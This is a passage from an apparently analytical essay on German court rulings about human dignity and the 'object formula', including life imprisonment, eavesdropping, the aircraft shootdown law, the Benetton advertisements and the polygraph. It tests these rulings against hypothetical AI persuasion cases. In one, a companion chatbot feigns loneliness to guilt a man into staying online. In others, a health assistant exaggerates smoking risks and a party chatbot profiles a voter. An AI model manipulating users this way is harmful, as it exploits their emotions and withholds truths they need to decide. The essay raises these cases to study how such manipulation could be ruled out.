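In 1973, according to the trial court in Verden, a Berlin police officer who dealt in drugs shot a customer who had threatened to report him. Life imprisonment was mandatory for this kind of murder under German law. The trial court doubted that the penalty was constitutional and referred the question to the Constitutional Court. The casebook extract *Life imprisonment* reports the trial court's argument that a prisoner with no possibility of returning to society becomes a mere object.

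In its judgment of 21 June 1977, the Constitutional Court largely accepted that premise. It held that the state may not turn an offender into "a mere object in the fight against crime" or lock anyone up without some chance of regaining liberty. But it upheld life imprisonment.

Much depended on what long imprisonment does to people, and the experts contradicted each other. A forensic psychiatrist who had examined more than a hundred prisoners after about twenty years in prison reported that their personalities were typically unharmed. A prison director with experience of 78 such prisoners said that a life sentence typically damages every part of a person's inner life. The judges found the evidence inconclusive and deferred to parliament, though they admitted it seemed dubious to resolve such doubts against the people whose rights were at stake. They were reassured that prisons had a duty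 to prepare even these inmates for release, and that the great majority did get out. The German states had pardoned 702 of them since the war, most after 15 to 25 years.

The Court considered pardons inadequate, however, because officials granted them at their own discretion. It required a statute setting out when and by what procedure a prisoner could be released, and based this requirement on the rule of law as well as dignity.

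The object formula alone does not establish a right to hope for release. Kant thought that murderers must die, and that executing them respected them as responsible beings, so someone could agree that a prisoner is not a mere object and still defend a sentence without hope. The Court drew its further premises from its own earlier decisions on rehabilitation and from the history of punishment, which it saw as a slow movement from cruel penalties to milder ones. It added that any judgement about what dignity requires "can only be based on current knowledge and is not valid indefinitely". The content of the dignity guarantee can therefore evidently change as psychology and penal practice change, even though the guarantee itself cannot be amended.

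Dignity also guarantees a prisoner only a chance of release. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 8 November 2006* (2006) confirmed that a prisoner who remains dangerous may be kept in prison until he dies without violating his dignity. Whether he is released depends largely on proportionality, which the authorities must apply strictly so that his chance stays specific and in principle realistic.

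### Microphones in the home (2004)

The dissenters of 1970 had warned that parliament might use the same reasoning to allow hidden microphones in people's homes. In 1998 parliament amended Article 13 of the constitution to allow them in investigations into particularly serious crimes. Unlike the 1968 amendment, this one involved the courts, since a panel of three judges normally has to issue a warrant.

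When the Constitutional Court reviewed the new power, it repeated that the state may not treat people as mere objects, but added that this view "has its limits", in Tony Weir's English translation. Being the target of a criminal investigation doesn't violate a person's dignity, but a type of measure does if it "generally calls into question their quality as a conscious subject", in the official translation of the *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004*.

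The word translated as "generally" is *grundsätzlich* in the German text published by the online criminal law journal HRR-Strafrecht. "In principle" is a better translation here. Weir's translation is looser still, referring to procedures that "disregard his individuality as a person". These differences would matter to anyone who copied the test into a scoring guide, because the companion chatbot's plea arguably disregards the man who wants to go to bed but hardly calls into question whether he is a subject.

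The Court had also changed its test since 1970, when it asked whether officials had shown contempt. It was now enough that officials "fail to respect the value accorded to all human beings as such", even if they had a worthy aim such as establishing the truth about a crime. On this point the Court was now closer to the 1970 dissent than to the majority. The newer wording also suits machines better, because raters can at least argue about whether a reply respects the user, while nobody knows how to establish that a chatbot feels contempt.

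But this test did not settle the case either. The judges held that secrecy by itself was not a violation, so they distinguished permissible from forbidden eavesdropping by whether it entered the inviolable core of private life, an area the state may not enter for any reason. The Court had developed this idea in older decisions and had already described it as established case law in a 1973 order on a secret tape recording. There it derived the core from the right to develop one's personality, read together with dignity.

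Police often can't tell whether a conversation belongs to the core until they have heard it, so the Federal Constitutional Court told them what to check beforehand. They must presume that talk in a home is private and may presume that talk on business premises is not. They must not listen when a suspect is alone or only with his family or other close confidants, unless specific facts suggest that the conversation will directly concern a crime. The core includes confession to a priest and some consultations with doctors, but not talk about crimes already committed. If the police still hear something intimate, they must stop listening, destroy the recording and not use what they heard.

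These rules are the most useful part of the five cases for somebody writing a specification. The police can apply them before they act, and another person can check afterwards whether they did. None of the philosophers' accounts of "merely as a means" includes anything as practical. However, the rules concern rooms, relationships and topics of conversation. An officer could follow all of them without having heard the words "mere object", so it is hard to say what the formula adds once the rules exist.

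The Court upheld the amendment but found much of the statute unconstitutional, partly because it did not stop the police from listening to suspects at home with their families. Two of the eight judges, Jaeger and Hohmann-Dennhardt, would have struck down the amendment as well.

In the judgment, the Court remarked that surveillance is incompatible with dignity if it lasts so long and covers so much of a person's life that officials could build a personality profile from it. This does little to help the anxious voter in the campaign case, because the Court was talking about recording almost everything a person does, and the party's chatbot builds its profile from a few typed lines.

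### Shooting down a hijacked aircraft (2006)

The formula came closest to deciding a case by itself in 2006. After the September 11 attacks, parliament had authorised the air force to shoot down, as a last resort, an aircraft intended for use as a weapon. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court found this incompatible with the right to life in conjunction with human dignity where innocent people were on board.

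The passengers and crew are already victims of the hijackers and can do nothing to change their situation. The judges reasoned that if the state shoots, it disposes of their lives to save others and so makes them mere objects of a rescue operation. They called it an unrealistic fiction that people who board an aircraft presumably consent to the air force shooting it down. They also held that it made no difference that the passengers would probably die within minutes, because the constitution protects a life however little of it remains. They rejected the argument that the passengers had become part of the weapon because it describes them as things. But if the hijackers are alone on board, the state may shoot, because it treats them as responsible subjects by responding to what they have chosen to do and could still stop doing.

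The passengers are probably not used as a means in Kant's sense. Kerstein's definition of use would require them to contribute to the rescue, but they contribute nothing, and the pilot who fires on the aircraft would much prefer it to be empty. They are in the way, like the spectator whom the usher shoves aside. The decision therefore depends on the wider word in Dürig's formula, "object", and a specification limited to "mere means" might not lead to the same result.

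The law would have failed even without the dignity argument. The Court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), explains that the federal parliament had no power to pass such a rule, and the case note *Aerial Security Law* lists this as a separate ground. Parliament could have gained that power by amending the constitution, but it can't use an amendment to remove the protection of dignity.

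The right to life alone would not have settled the case. Lepsius, a legal scholar who analysed the decision in the German Law Journal, puts that right first and says the state violates it by deliberately killing innocent people. But the constitution allows statutes to restrict the right to life, and a government could have argued that killing a few hundred people was proportionate if it saved thousands. The object formula ruled out that argument by forbidding any comparison of the numbers.

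### The National Democratic Party (2017)

The constitution lets the Court ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. The Bundesrat, the chamber in which the state governments sit, asked the Court to ban the National Democratic Party, a small far-right party, but the judges refused on 17 January 2017. They agreed that the party's aims violated human dignity, because it wanted a state built on an ethnically defined people, in which everyone of other descent would have an inferior status. But they saw no concrete signs that it could succeed. In more than fifty years it had never won a seat in the federal parliament, and by the time of the ruling it had lost its last seats in the state parliaments.

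The judges restated the ban on treating people as mere objects and the protection of their status as subjects, but they condemned the party's programme because it violated equality. Everybody has the same dignity, so a state may not make a person's legal standing depend on ancestry. This reasoning doesn't require anyone to be used, and a party that wants to expel people isn't trying to use them. Nazi race law was also an obvious comparison, and most German lawyers would have known the answer before consulting the formula.

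### Why the Court reads an absolute guarantee narrowly

Under the court's working rule, a public authority violates a person's dignity if its treatment of him calls into question, in principle, his status as a subject. Judges decide this case by case. No purpose can justify a violation once they have found one, which is a major reason they so seldom do.

With most constitutional rights, German judges ask whether the state has interfered and then whether it had a good enough reason. They can interpret interference broadly because they can still clear harmless and justified cases at the second step. With dignity there is no second step, so the state loses once the judges find that it has interfered. If officials violated dignity whenever they overrode somebody's will, Germany could not have taxes or prisons. The judges therefore have to set a high threshold for interference, and anything that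 would normally count as a justification can matter only by affecting where they set it.

In 1970 the majority of the Federal Constitutional Court treated the need for secrecy as part of the evidence that the wiretaps expressed no contempt. In 2004 the Court refused to weigh the core of private life against the interests of law enforcement. But it also said that whether something belongs to the core depends partly on how far it "affects the sphere of others or interests of the common good". The protection is therefore absolute only within a boundary that judges draw partly by considering other people's interests and the public interest. This can be defended, since a conversation about a murder is not only the business of the two people having it.

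In *A Pantomime of Privacy* (2017), Miller, an American scholar of German law, examines the role this leaves for proportionality. His main example is a 2016 decision on the surveillance powers of the federal criminal police. The Court left most of these intrusive powers in place but demanded many small corrections, such as precise deadlines for deleting data and careful records of each operation. Miller thinks this falls well short of a right to be let alone. People under surveillance might value a deletion deadline more than he does, but he is surely right that the Court relies mostly on proportionality in practice.

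None of the five cases is about persuasion, unlike the German decisions on lie detectors and advertising, so applying their rule to a chatbot involves some guesswork. The farewell case would probably pass the court's test. The companion exploits the man's kindness to keep him online for forty minutes, but he can leave whenever he likes, and nobody has denied his status as a person who makes his own decisions. Even if Article 1 bound private companies directly, a judge would have trouble finding that the companion's reply violates the same provision that forbids torture. Yet a workable test of AI persuasion has to reject that reply. A developer could lower the threshold for a violation until the test rejects it, but the test might then also reject an assistant telling a user that his daughter would be glad if he saw a doctor. The developer would need exceptions for such cases, which an absolute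 prohibition doesn't allow.

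## How have courts treated influence on a person's mind?

German courts have argued at length about human dignity in two disputes that come closer to persuasion, one about advertisements that aroused pity and the other about lie detectors. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH in German), Germany's highest court for civil and criminal matters, decided cases in both. The Constitutional Court can overturn the BGH's judgments, but only for serious mistakes about constitutional rights.

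### The Benetton advertisements

In 1993, the magazine Stern ran photographs from a campaign by the clothing company Benetton, according to *Controversial Ad Campaign Banned* (2001), a news report by the German broadcaster DW. They showed a duck covered in oil, children at hard labour in a poor country, and naked buttocks stamped with the words "H.I.V. POSITIVE". The photographs advertised no particular product and carried only the slogan "United Colors of Benetton" in a small green box.

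An association that fights unfair competition asked Stern's publisher not to print the advertisements again. The publisher refused, and the association sued under the Unfair Competition Act, which at the time prohibited business conduct contrary to good morals. On 6 July 1995 the BGH upheld bans on all three advertisements.

The BGH had separate objections to Benetton's advertisements on behalf of viewers and on behalf of people with HIV. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgement of the First Senate of 12 December 2000* (2000) describes how the BGH thought the campaign affected viewers. They would see suffering and feel pity and helplessness. Because the company appeared to share their concern, they would come to identify with its name and eventually with its business. The BGH accepted that companies may comment on public affairs, even to improve their reputation, but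 it thought Benetton was adding nothing substantial to any debate.

This is a good description of influence that bypasses judgement, since feeling sorry for a duck is no reason to prefer one jumper to another. Yet the BGH treated such influence only as a breach of good morals. It applied human dignity only to the H.I.V. picture, which it thought presented people with AIDS as branded and shut out of society. It worried that younger viewers, who wouldn't necessarily connect the stamp with past persecution, might get used to the idea of branding people.

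On 12 December 2000 the Constitutional Court reversed both of the 1995 judgments because they violated the freedom of the press. It described the rule against exploiting pity as an acceptable social convention, but found no interest behind it important enough to justify a ban. Advertisers also arouse sexual desire and a longing for freedom or fame, and the judges saw no reason to treat pity as worse. They also held that the state may not restrict speech just to spare people the sight of misery, though they thought disgusting or terrifying pictures might be different. Neither court suggested that someone who comes to like a brand out of pity is being used merely as a means to increase its sales.

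The Constitutional Court took the complaint about people with HIV more seriously. It agreed that courts may ban an advertisement that humiliates or ostracises people, even if freedom of expression would otherwise protect it. But the stamp could be read either as endorsing the exclusion of people with HIV or as criticising society for it, and the judges found the second reading at least as likely. They remarked that the same photograph could have advertised a congress on AIDS. The BGH had to decide the case again and consider the critical reading.

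### The second ban and the second reversal

The BGH banned the HIV advertisement again on 6 December 2001. Palzer (2002) reports in *Federal Supreme Court Confirms Shock Advertising Ban* that the court now conceded that the picture could be an appeal for solidarity, but held that the overwhelming majority would see a company drawing attention to itself. It now objected that Benetton was using the suffering of people with HIV to make money, rather than that the picture insulted them. Völzmann (2014) shows in *Geschlechtsdiskriminierende Wirtschaftswerbung*, a study of sexist advertising, that the BGH relied on the object formula and the subject-quality test. In the BGH's view, people with HIV and their fate had become an object for a company to use in pursuing profit.

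That ruling applied the formula very literally. The Constitutional Court reversed it on 11 March 2003. Palzer's *Constitutional Court Overturns Shock Advertising Ruling Again* (2003) reports that the court held that a company's wish to profit from the attention didn't justify such a harsh accusation. According to Smith's *More Disagreement Over Human Dignity*, the judges conceded that Benetton was using the misery of AIDS for commercial purposes and that a non-commercial picture might be morally preferable.

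Smith points out that the judges seem to treat the advertiser's purpose as both relevant and irrelevant. He resolves this by arguing that purpose is part of the context and can change what an advertisement means, but that once a court has settled the meaning, purpose cannot turn a respectful message into a violation of dignity. He leaves open how a court would treat an advertisement that was hard to interpret but seemed designed both to sell things and to stir up racial hatred.

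By 2003 the two courts agreed that viewers could read the picture as social criticism, that Benetton wanted to profit from it, and that dignity limits free speech. They disagreed only about whether profiting from people's suffering is enough to make those people mere objects, which the object formula leaves open. The BGH considered how the company was using people with HIV, while the Constitutional Court focused on the picture's message about them.

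Concern for press freedom explains part of this dispute, because the Constitutional Court required specific reasons for any finding that the exercise of a basic right violates dignity. But it also said that a real violation would override freedom of expression without any balancing. The result therefore depended on whether there was a violation, and the two courts disagreed about that.

Völzmann raises a different problem with the second ban. The BGH's judges relied on their own experience of life instead of evidence when they said that people with HIV would feel demeaned. She objects that the people affected are unlikely to all judge the picture alike, and that a court that presumes their feelings lets the state decide when someone's dignity has suffered. On her view, the same picture can violate one person's dignity but not another's. This may well be true, but it would be awkward for anyone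 scoring a chatbot, since the verdict on a reply would depend on which user received it.

### The lie detector

A lie detector, or polygraph, records responses such as blood pressure, pulse, breathing and skin conductivity while someone answers questions. It measures a person's reactions rather than persuading him, but the BGH's first decision about it concerned free will. On 16 February 1954, the court barred the polygraph from criminal proceedings, regardless of whether the suspect agreed or the machine worked. It reasoned that the suspect also answers unconsciously and can't prevent this. The court held that this violated his freedom to make up his own mind and act accordingly, which it derived from the dignity clause and the law on interrogation.

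Many courts followed this ruling. Austria's supreme court, the OGH (1977), cited it when declaring the polygraph inadmissible regardless of consent. Dürig agreed with the ruling, and in his commentary on the constitution he called such tests a process that robs people of their soul and dignity.

The law changed with a case from Mannheim, in which a man accused of sexually abusing a child asked for a polygraph test to support his denial. The trial court refused, partly because the test would make him a "mere object of the proceedings", and convicted him. On 17 December 1998, the BGH (1998) upheld the conviction but rejected this reason. It held that a suspect who agrees to the test remains a subject, and that the examiner can't get usable measurements without his cooperation. The court reasoned that dignity includes the freedom to decide about oneself, so refusing him the test for the sake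 of his dignity would be "protection" that he neither wanted nor needed.

The judges also no longer believed that the polygraph offers a view into the soul. Expert witnesses had told them that no bodily reaction is specific to lying, and that nobody can reliably infer a particular thought or feeling from the measurements. Judges may already take note when a defendant blushes or sweats, and psychologists' tests probe the unconscious without anyone objecting on grounds of dignity.

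In 1954 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) said that the quality of the lie detector made no difference, but in 1998 it called the experts' evidence decisive. It is odd for a dignity ruling to depend on how well a machine works. If a machine could really tell what a person was thinking, part of the 1998 reasoning would fail, leaving only the argument from consent. The Federal Constitutional Court avoided the issue in its own 1998 decision. It said that the ban on lie detectors was meant to protect the accused's dignity, and that the ban wouldn't automatically violate his rights even if it went further than necessary.

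The defendant still lost, because the BGH found the polygraph completely unsuitable as evidence. In the most common version of the test, three of ten questions concern the crime, and three or four others concern older misconduct, such as stealing at school. Examiners expect a guilty person to react more strongly to the questions about the crime and an innocent person to those about older misconduct. They score each pair of reactions from −3 to +3 and add the scores. They treat a total of −6 or below as a sign of guilt, +6 or above as a sign of innocence, and anything in between as inconclusive.

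The BGH objected that an innocent man may be just as frightened as a guilty one by polygraph questions about the crime, because he could lose his job or the custody of his children. Published studies gave success rates of roughly 70 to 90 per cent, but researchers had mostly counted only cases where something later confirmed the result. In one Canadian study, only 89 of the 402 cases in which police had tested suspects entered the analysis. Confessions confirmed all 52 "guilty" results among those 89, and physical evidence also supported just one of them. Since failing a test can itself lead someone to confess, perhaps falsely, a confession is poor proof that the test was right.

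The case comment *Untersuchung mittels eines Polygraphen (Lügendetektor) als ungeeignetes Beweismittel* covers a 2010 decision in which the BGH stood by its fundamental objections to the polygraph test as evidence.

### Section 136a

Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure has listed forbidden interrogation methods since 1950. Under section 136a, interrogators may not threaten a suspect with unlawful measures or promise him advantages that the law doesn't provide for, according to the University of Würzburg's *Examinatorium Strafprozessrecht*, a set of worksheets for law students. They also may not impair his freedom of will by ill-treatment, exhaustion, physical interference, drugs, torment, deception or hypnosis, according to another of the university's worksheets.

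The suspect's consent makes no difference. If the police hypnotise a man at his own request, the court may not use what he says, even if he wants it to. So in 1998 it mattered whether the polygraph belonged on the list of banned methods, because the BGH could give weight to the defendant's consent only if it did not. The judges found the polygraph much less serious than hypnosis, which switches off the will and narrows a person's attention to what the hypnotist wants, or truth drugs, which at least weaken the will.

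They also considered the worry that innocent suspects would feel forced to take the test because refusing looks like an admission of guilt. They answered that courts must not hold a suspect's refusal against him, just as they must not hold his silence against him. This is correct as law, though a suspect might reasonably doubt that judges can ignore the refusal.

The list isn't exhaustive, so judges can add methods that are about as serious. They also interpret "deception" narrowly, because it intrudes less than the other methods. The University of Würzburg worksheet tells students to distinguish it from permissible tricks. Simply questioning someone without revealing the investigation behind it doesn't count as deception, and neither does using undercover officers. But the BGH indicated that an examiner would go too far if he used marked cards to convince a suspect that the polygraph works.

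The rule that excludes improperly obtained statements applies only to an interrogation, in which someone openly acting as an official demands information. According to the headnotes of a recent BGH decision in the online journal HRRS, a suspect was not under interrogation when he volunteered remarks during a forensic examination, after officials had told him they wouldn't question him because of his health. The same code, in the translation *Germany Criminal Procedure Code*, also allows police officers to live under a false identity while investigating certain serious crimes. They need the prosecutor's consent, and usually a court's as well if they are investigating a particular suspect.

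### Do lists work better than dignity?

The two disputes suggest that courts reach more consistent answers when lawmakers have specified which techniques are forbidden and in what settings. By 1998 the BGH could take the ban on hypnosis for granted and argue only about whether the polygraph resembled it. In the Benetton case the BGH had only a general clause about good morals and an even more general idea of dignity, and the Constitutional Court reversed it twice. Lawmakers have since made advertising law more specific. Völzmann notes that the Unfair Competition Act now has an annex of practices that are always unlawful towards consumers.

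But two disputes are a small sample, and a biased one for much the same reason as the Canadian polygraph cases. People rarely take a case to the highest courts when the answer is obvious, so those courts' decisions may make dignity look more contested than it is in everyday practice. The 1954 ruling also held for 44 years, longer than many statutes last, and criminal courts mostly followed it.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) describes section 136a, which bans certain interrogation methods, as giving concrete form to the dignity clause, so the section isn't really an alternative to dignity. Lawmakers needed some idea of why drugging a suspect is wrong before they could ban it, and judges need one to assess new methods. That idea may be the one in the comparison with hypnosis, where the BGH asked whether the method disables a person's will. This is easier to investigate than whether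 the method makes him an object. But the test probably sets too high a bar for chatbots, since a man who stays up another forty minutes with his AI companion still has a will of his own.

European Union lawmakers have also prohibited particular manipulative techniques in AI systems, but German interrogation law is an imperfect model for such rules. An interrogation has a beginning and an end, an official conducts it, and judges can exclude the evidence it produces. A conversation with a chatbot may move from a recipe to a divorce to a purchase with no clear boundary, and by the time anyone reviews it, the user has already acted. The state also has power over a suspect, whereas a chatbot's user can usually close the window. That is a reason to restrict chatbots less than police, but police have crimes to solve, which is a reason for using tricks that doesn't apply to chatbots.

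Advertising is a closer comparison in some ways, since the persuader is a private company with something to sell. The Benetton decisions suggest that a company may arouse pity for commercial gain without violating anybody's dignity. But the suffering in those photographs was real, and everyone saw the same pictures and could argue about them in public. In the farewell case, the chatbot asks for pity for its own loneliness, which it has probably made up. It does so in private, while the man is deciding whether to go to bed. A developer could therefore accept the Constitutional Court's Benetton decisions in full and still forbid the chatbot's reply.

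Most of these rules would not prohibit the campaign case. The party's chatbot says nothing false, and the narrow reading of "deception" also allows police to hide why they are asking. The 1954 objection to reading people's involuntary signals comes closer to applying, and the voter, unlike the defendant in Mannheim, hasn't agreed to anything. But the chatbot works from sentences she chose to type, so its profiling is perhaps more like a judge noticing a blush. A developer who wanted to forbid the profiling would have to say so in the specification.

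In the smoker case, a rule modelled on section 136a would forbid exaggerating the risk, however good the cause and even if the smoker consented. Disregarding consent makes sense in a police station, where a suspect may agree because he is afraid of how a refusal will look. It makes less sense when a man at home tells his health assistant to frighten him into quitting by any means, including exaggeration. Refusing him might be the kind of unwanted protection that the BGH rejected in 1998.

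## Is dignity too vague to decide cases?

Whether a smoker may agree to let his health assistant frighten him with false figures depends on whether people can waive their own dignity. Dürig's formula doesn't settle that, and the courts that apply it have given opposite answers. Critics of dignity think such gaps are typical. Some argue that the word is empty until someone fills it with other values, some that it adds nothing to respect for people's choices, and some that judges use it for incompatible ends. These complaints can't all be completely right, because if dignity just meant respect for choices, it wouldn't be empty.

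### Is the formula empty?

The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer called Kant's phrase "human dignity" "the shibboleth of all perplexed and empty-headed moralists". McCrudden (2008) quotes the line in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, a survey of how courts use the term. Schopenhauer objected to Kant's definition of dignity as an unconditional value beyond all comparison. He argued that to value a thing is to compare it with something else, so an incomparable value makes as little sense as a highest number. But he seems to overlook that we can refuse to trade a thing without ranking it. For example, a mother can refuse to sell her child at any price without comparing the child's value to anything else's.

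Schopenhauer's other objection is better. A state that executes a murderer to deter others uses the murderer merely as a means, yet Schopenhauer thought the state had good reason to do so. If some mere uses of people are acceptable, we need a further standard to identify the wrong ones.

Several German writers have made a similar complaint about the dignity clause. The constitutional lawyer Erhard Denninger argued in 1973 that the word leaves judges almost unlimited room for interpretation, so it can't determine a decision in advance. According to Tiedemann (2014), in *Was ist Menschenwürde?*, an introduction to the subject, Denninger still thought the empty formula was politically useful, because everybody can agree to it and citizens therefore come to see the state's decisions as expressions of their own values. Tiedemann finds this alarming. He argues that if the word has no content, judges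 who apply it are passing off their own politics as law, and lawyers ought to say so and stop using it. He tries to show in the book that it does have content.

Norbert Hoerster, a German legal philosopher, made the complaint more precise. He argued that dignity protects only legitimate self-determination, so a court needs some other standard to decide what is legitimate before it can find a violation. Fahmy's definition of using someone merely as a means had the same weakness, since we needed a list of duties before we could apply it. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has added that people often appeal to dignity to stop a conversation. If Hoerster is right, this stops the conversation before anyone has defended the value that actually decides the case.

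The word "merely" also causes trouble. *Treating Others as Means, but not Merely as Means* (2018) argues that without strict criteria for "merely", people can excuse a wrongful act by claiming that they also respect the person as an end. Its case study is the debate about saviour siblings, children conceived partly to donate tissue to a sick brother or sister. The maker of a companion chatbot could make the same excuse. It keeps the man in the farewell case talking to earn revenue, but because it also keeps him company, it could claim that it doesn't use him *merely* as a means.

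One way to answer the charge of emptiness is to test the formula on cases that hardly anyone disputes. In *Die Würde der Verletzlichen*, Engi (2022) tests it on the Holocaust and on a person whom the police force, for no good reason, to strip naked in front of a crowd. A ban on using people as means doesn't explain either wrong well. It is hard to name a purpose for which the murdered Jews were the means, and the order to strip is degrading partly because it serves no purpose. The ban also condemns too much, as Parfit's example of the gangster and the barista suggested.

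Engi finds the word "object" more helpful. He reads it as the opposite of "subject", meaning someone who can make decisions about himself and his actions. Neither the Jews nor the stripped person could do that. But a conscript can't either, and conscription doesn't normally count as a violation of dignity.

These results are awkward for the formula, but they also show that it has content, because an empty formula couldn't give a wrong answer. Another example is Engi's view that a liar doesn't normally degrade the person he lies to into an object. Korsgaard, who saw deception as a model case of treating someone as a mere means, would disagree, and so would anyone who hoped to use the formula against the assistant that lies to the smoker.

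In a reply to McCrudden, the human rights lawyer Carozza (2008) defends the undisputed core of dignity on practical grounds. He argues that this core may seem obvious to lawyers in stable democracies, but much of the world still has secret killings, disappearances and torture, and the victims will gladly take whatever protection it offers. He also cites President George W. Bush, who complained in 2006 that the ban on "outrages upon human dignity" in the Geneva Conventions was "wide open to interpretation". Bush was talking about how his government had to treat its detainees, and people accused of violating a standard have an interest in calling it vague.

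Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, try to refute the sceptic by asking whether you could rationally consent to someone beheading you merely because of your skin colour or your religion. They argue that any sincere reason for answering no amounts to claiming dignity for yourself. A sceptic might reply that you don't need to be a Kantian to answer no, because you want to go on living and skin colour is no reason to kill anyone. Even if the argument works, it shows only that everyone recognises an extreme violation. Hanna and Kazim also observe that many documents on AI ethics appeal to dignity, but none they know of adequately explains it.

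So the formula has some content, but its clear cases are those in which people kill or humiliate others they have power over. To decide whether the companion degrades the man in the farewell case, we need some idea of how much emotional pressure a company may put on a lonely person. The formula doesn't supply that, so Hoerster's complaint still holds for cases like this.

### Does dignity add anything to autonomy?

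In 2003 the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in the British Medical Journal that dignity is "a useless concept" that medical ethics could drop without losing anything. An essay in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* summarises her case. At worst, she thinks, people use the word as a slogan in place of an argument. Otherwise they use it to restate a principle that already has a clearer name. When they speak of dying with dignity, they mean that patients should make their own decisions about life-sustaining treatment. Elsewhere they mean respect for persons, medical confidentiality, or a ban on discrimination and abuse.

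The psychologist Steven Pinker took up this argument in 2008, in a hostile magazine review of the Council's volume. He added that people trade dignity away all the time, for example by having a colonoscopy to protect their health or accepting a body search to fly safely. If he is right, it is odd for courts to forbid weighing dignity against anything else.

The philosopher Michael Rosen's 2012 history of dignity suggests an answer to Pinker. Rosen separates several meanings of the word, including high rank, the inner worth of every human being, and a composed bearing. A patient in a hospital gown that doesn't close at the back loses some of his composed bearing but none of his inner worth. Pinker's examples therefore show how easily the word misleads, but they don't show that people trade away what Article 1 protects.

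The philosopher Linda Barclay, whose argument is reported by the news site BioEdge, offers a reply to Macklin. Barclay points out that hospital staff often treat patients as social inferiors and ignore their privacy and decorum. She cites a researcher who found that sick, homeless and poor people face rudeness, condescension and contempt every day. She concludes that treating people with dignity isn't the same as respecting them as persons or respecting their autonomy. A doctor could explain an operation accurately and obtain the patient's free consent while sneering at him throughout. If Macklin replied that "respect for persons" covers the sneer, that phrase would become as broad as "dignity", and using it instead would make nothing clearer.

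Barclay's point also applies to AI assistants. Suppose that in the vaccination case the assistant gives the woman the same true reasons and accepts her refusal, but tells her that people of her education usually struggle with statistics. It has respected her choice but insulted her. A rule about dignity would forbid the insult, which a rule about autonomy might allow. But the insult is manipulation only if the assistant is trying to shame her into agreeing. Dignity adds a standard of courtesy here, which developers may well want, but it doesn't help them separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation.

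Macklin's challenge is harder to meet in the persuasion cases. We can already say that the companion exploits the man's guilt to bypass his judgement, and that the health assistant denies the smoker the truth he needs for his decision. Both are complaints about autonomy. Adding that the man was "degraded to an object" makes the first complaint sound more serious, but it isn't clear that it would change anybody's verdict. One could test this by comparing scores with and without that claim.

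However, Macklin's argument fails as a general claim about what "dignity" means. Courts have several times used dignity to stop people from doing what they had chosen to do. Even if those courts were wrong, they can't have meant autonomy by the word.

### When the person agreed

McCrudden, who taught human rights law at Oxford, accepts that courts around the world share a minimal idea of dignity, in which every human being has intrinsic worth, other people must respect that worth, and the state exists for the sake of individuals. He finds no agreement beyond that minimum. German constitutional judges held that a foetus has dignity. Hungarian constitutional judges left it to parliament to decide whether a foetus is a person, and the French Constitutional Council let parliament balance dignity against the freedom of women. An American Supreme Court justice invoked dignity against judging people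 by their ancestry, while Indian and South African judges have treated affirmative action as a way to achieve dignity. An Israeli judge cautiously suggested that a show in which men wrestled alligators humiliated the animals.

He concludes that dignity gives judges more discretion and is "open to significant judicial manipulation". Cases in which the supposed victim agreed test this well, because the judge has to decide whether to protect people's choices or to protect people from those choices.

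In 1981 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that peep shows violated the performer's dignity. A naked woman stood on a revolving stage, and customers in separate booths put in coins to look at her for a set time. According to Engi, the judges thought the show gave her a degrading, object-like role because it isolated her as an object of lust in front of voyeurs she couldn't see. They held that her consent made no difference because dignity is an objective value that an individual can't effectively waive. In their view, consent rules out a violation only if the act would have been a violation solely because consent was missing.

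That last rule is sensible, since taking someone's coat is theft only if he hasn't agreed, whereas enslaving him is wrong even if he has. But it doesn't help decide whether a peep show is more like borrowing a coat or like slavery. German legal opinion, as Engi describes it, mostly doesn't hold that voluntary prostitution violates dignity, and it is hard to see why a woman behind glass should count as an object if a prostitute does not. McCrudden notes that a later decision did not keep the approach of the 1981 one. The Swiss Federal Court reached the same result about peep shows without mentioning dignity, which gives Macklin some support.

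The next dispute was about dwarf-throwing, in which people throw a very short man for entertainment. A German administrative court in Neustadt found in 1992 that it violated dignity, for much the same reasons as in the peep-show case. On 27 October 1995 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld local bans on it. Manuel Wackenheim, who had earned his living by being thrown, took France to the United Nations Human Rights Committee. He argued that there was little other work for people like him and that dignity consists in having a job. The Committee rejected his complaint in July 2002, holding that considerations of public order that included human dignity could justify the ban.

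Wackenheim's argument deserves more respect than it got. He and the French authorities both appealed to dignity, and both could have quoted Dürig. The authorities could say that the audience was using him as a projectile, while he could say that the authorities were disposing of his livelihood, without regard to what he wanted, to express a public moral standard. He may have been wrong about his own interests, and spectators may have learned to treat other people of his height with contempt. But that contempt would harm those other people, and justifying the ban on that ground would require evidence that it happened.

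The European Court of Justice faced a similar problem in its 2004 Omega ruling. German authorities had banned a laser game in which players pretended to kill one another by firing at sensors on their jackets. The players had all chosen to take part. The German government defended the ban on the same grounds as the bans on peep shows and dwarf-throwing. The company running the game objected that the game was lawful in other member states and that a restriction on trade had to rest on an idea of rights common to all of them. The judges ruled that Germany could enforce its own conception of dignity even if other countries didn't share it. McCrudden infers that they accepted that the word may mean different things in different countries.

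On 26 February 2020, the German Constitutional Court took the opposite view of consent. It struck down a 2015 law that made it a crime to offer help with suicide as a regular service. The court held that the right to develop one's personality, read together with dignity, includes a right to a self-determined death. A person may take her own life, and accept help from anyone willing to give it, whether or not she is ill. Her decision expresses the autonomy that dignity protects, so dignity is no reason to stop her. It seems strange that respect for a woman's dignity lets her choose to die if she may not waive that dignity by undressing for money.

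The two decisions can be reconciled. A peep show presents a woman to customers as a thing, whereas someone who helps a person die may treat her with great care. Different courts also made the decisions, almost forty years apart. But the principle of the peep-show decision, that dignity isn't the individual's to give up, is hard to reconcile with the later judgment and with the BGH's 1998 ruling on the polygraph.

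Tiedemann has a good explanation of why this keeps happening. He argues that German lawyers have used two conceptions of dignity side by side. In the first, a person's freedom expresses her dignity only when she uses it responsibly, in keeping with duties to God and society. In the second, dignity is her power to determine her own life. Dürig held the first view, but his formula fits both, which Tiedemann thinks helped it spread to constitutional law in other countries. Engi makes the similar point that the formula doesn't specify whether a person counts as an object from her own standpoint or from an observer's. Wackenheim looked like a projectile to an observer but saw himself as a man at work.

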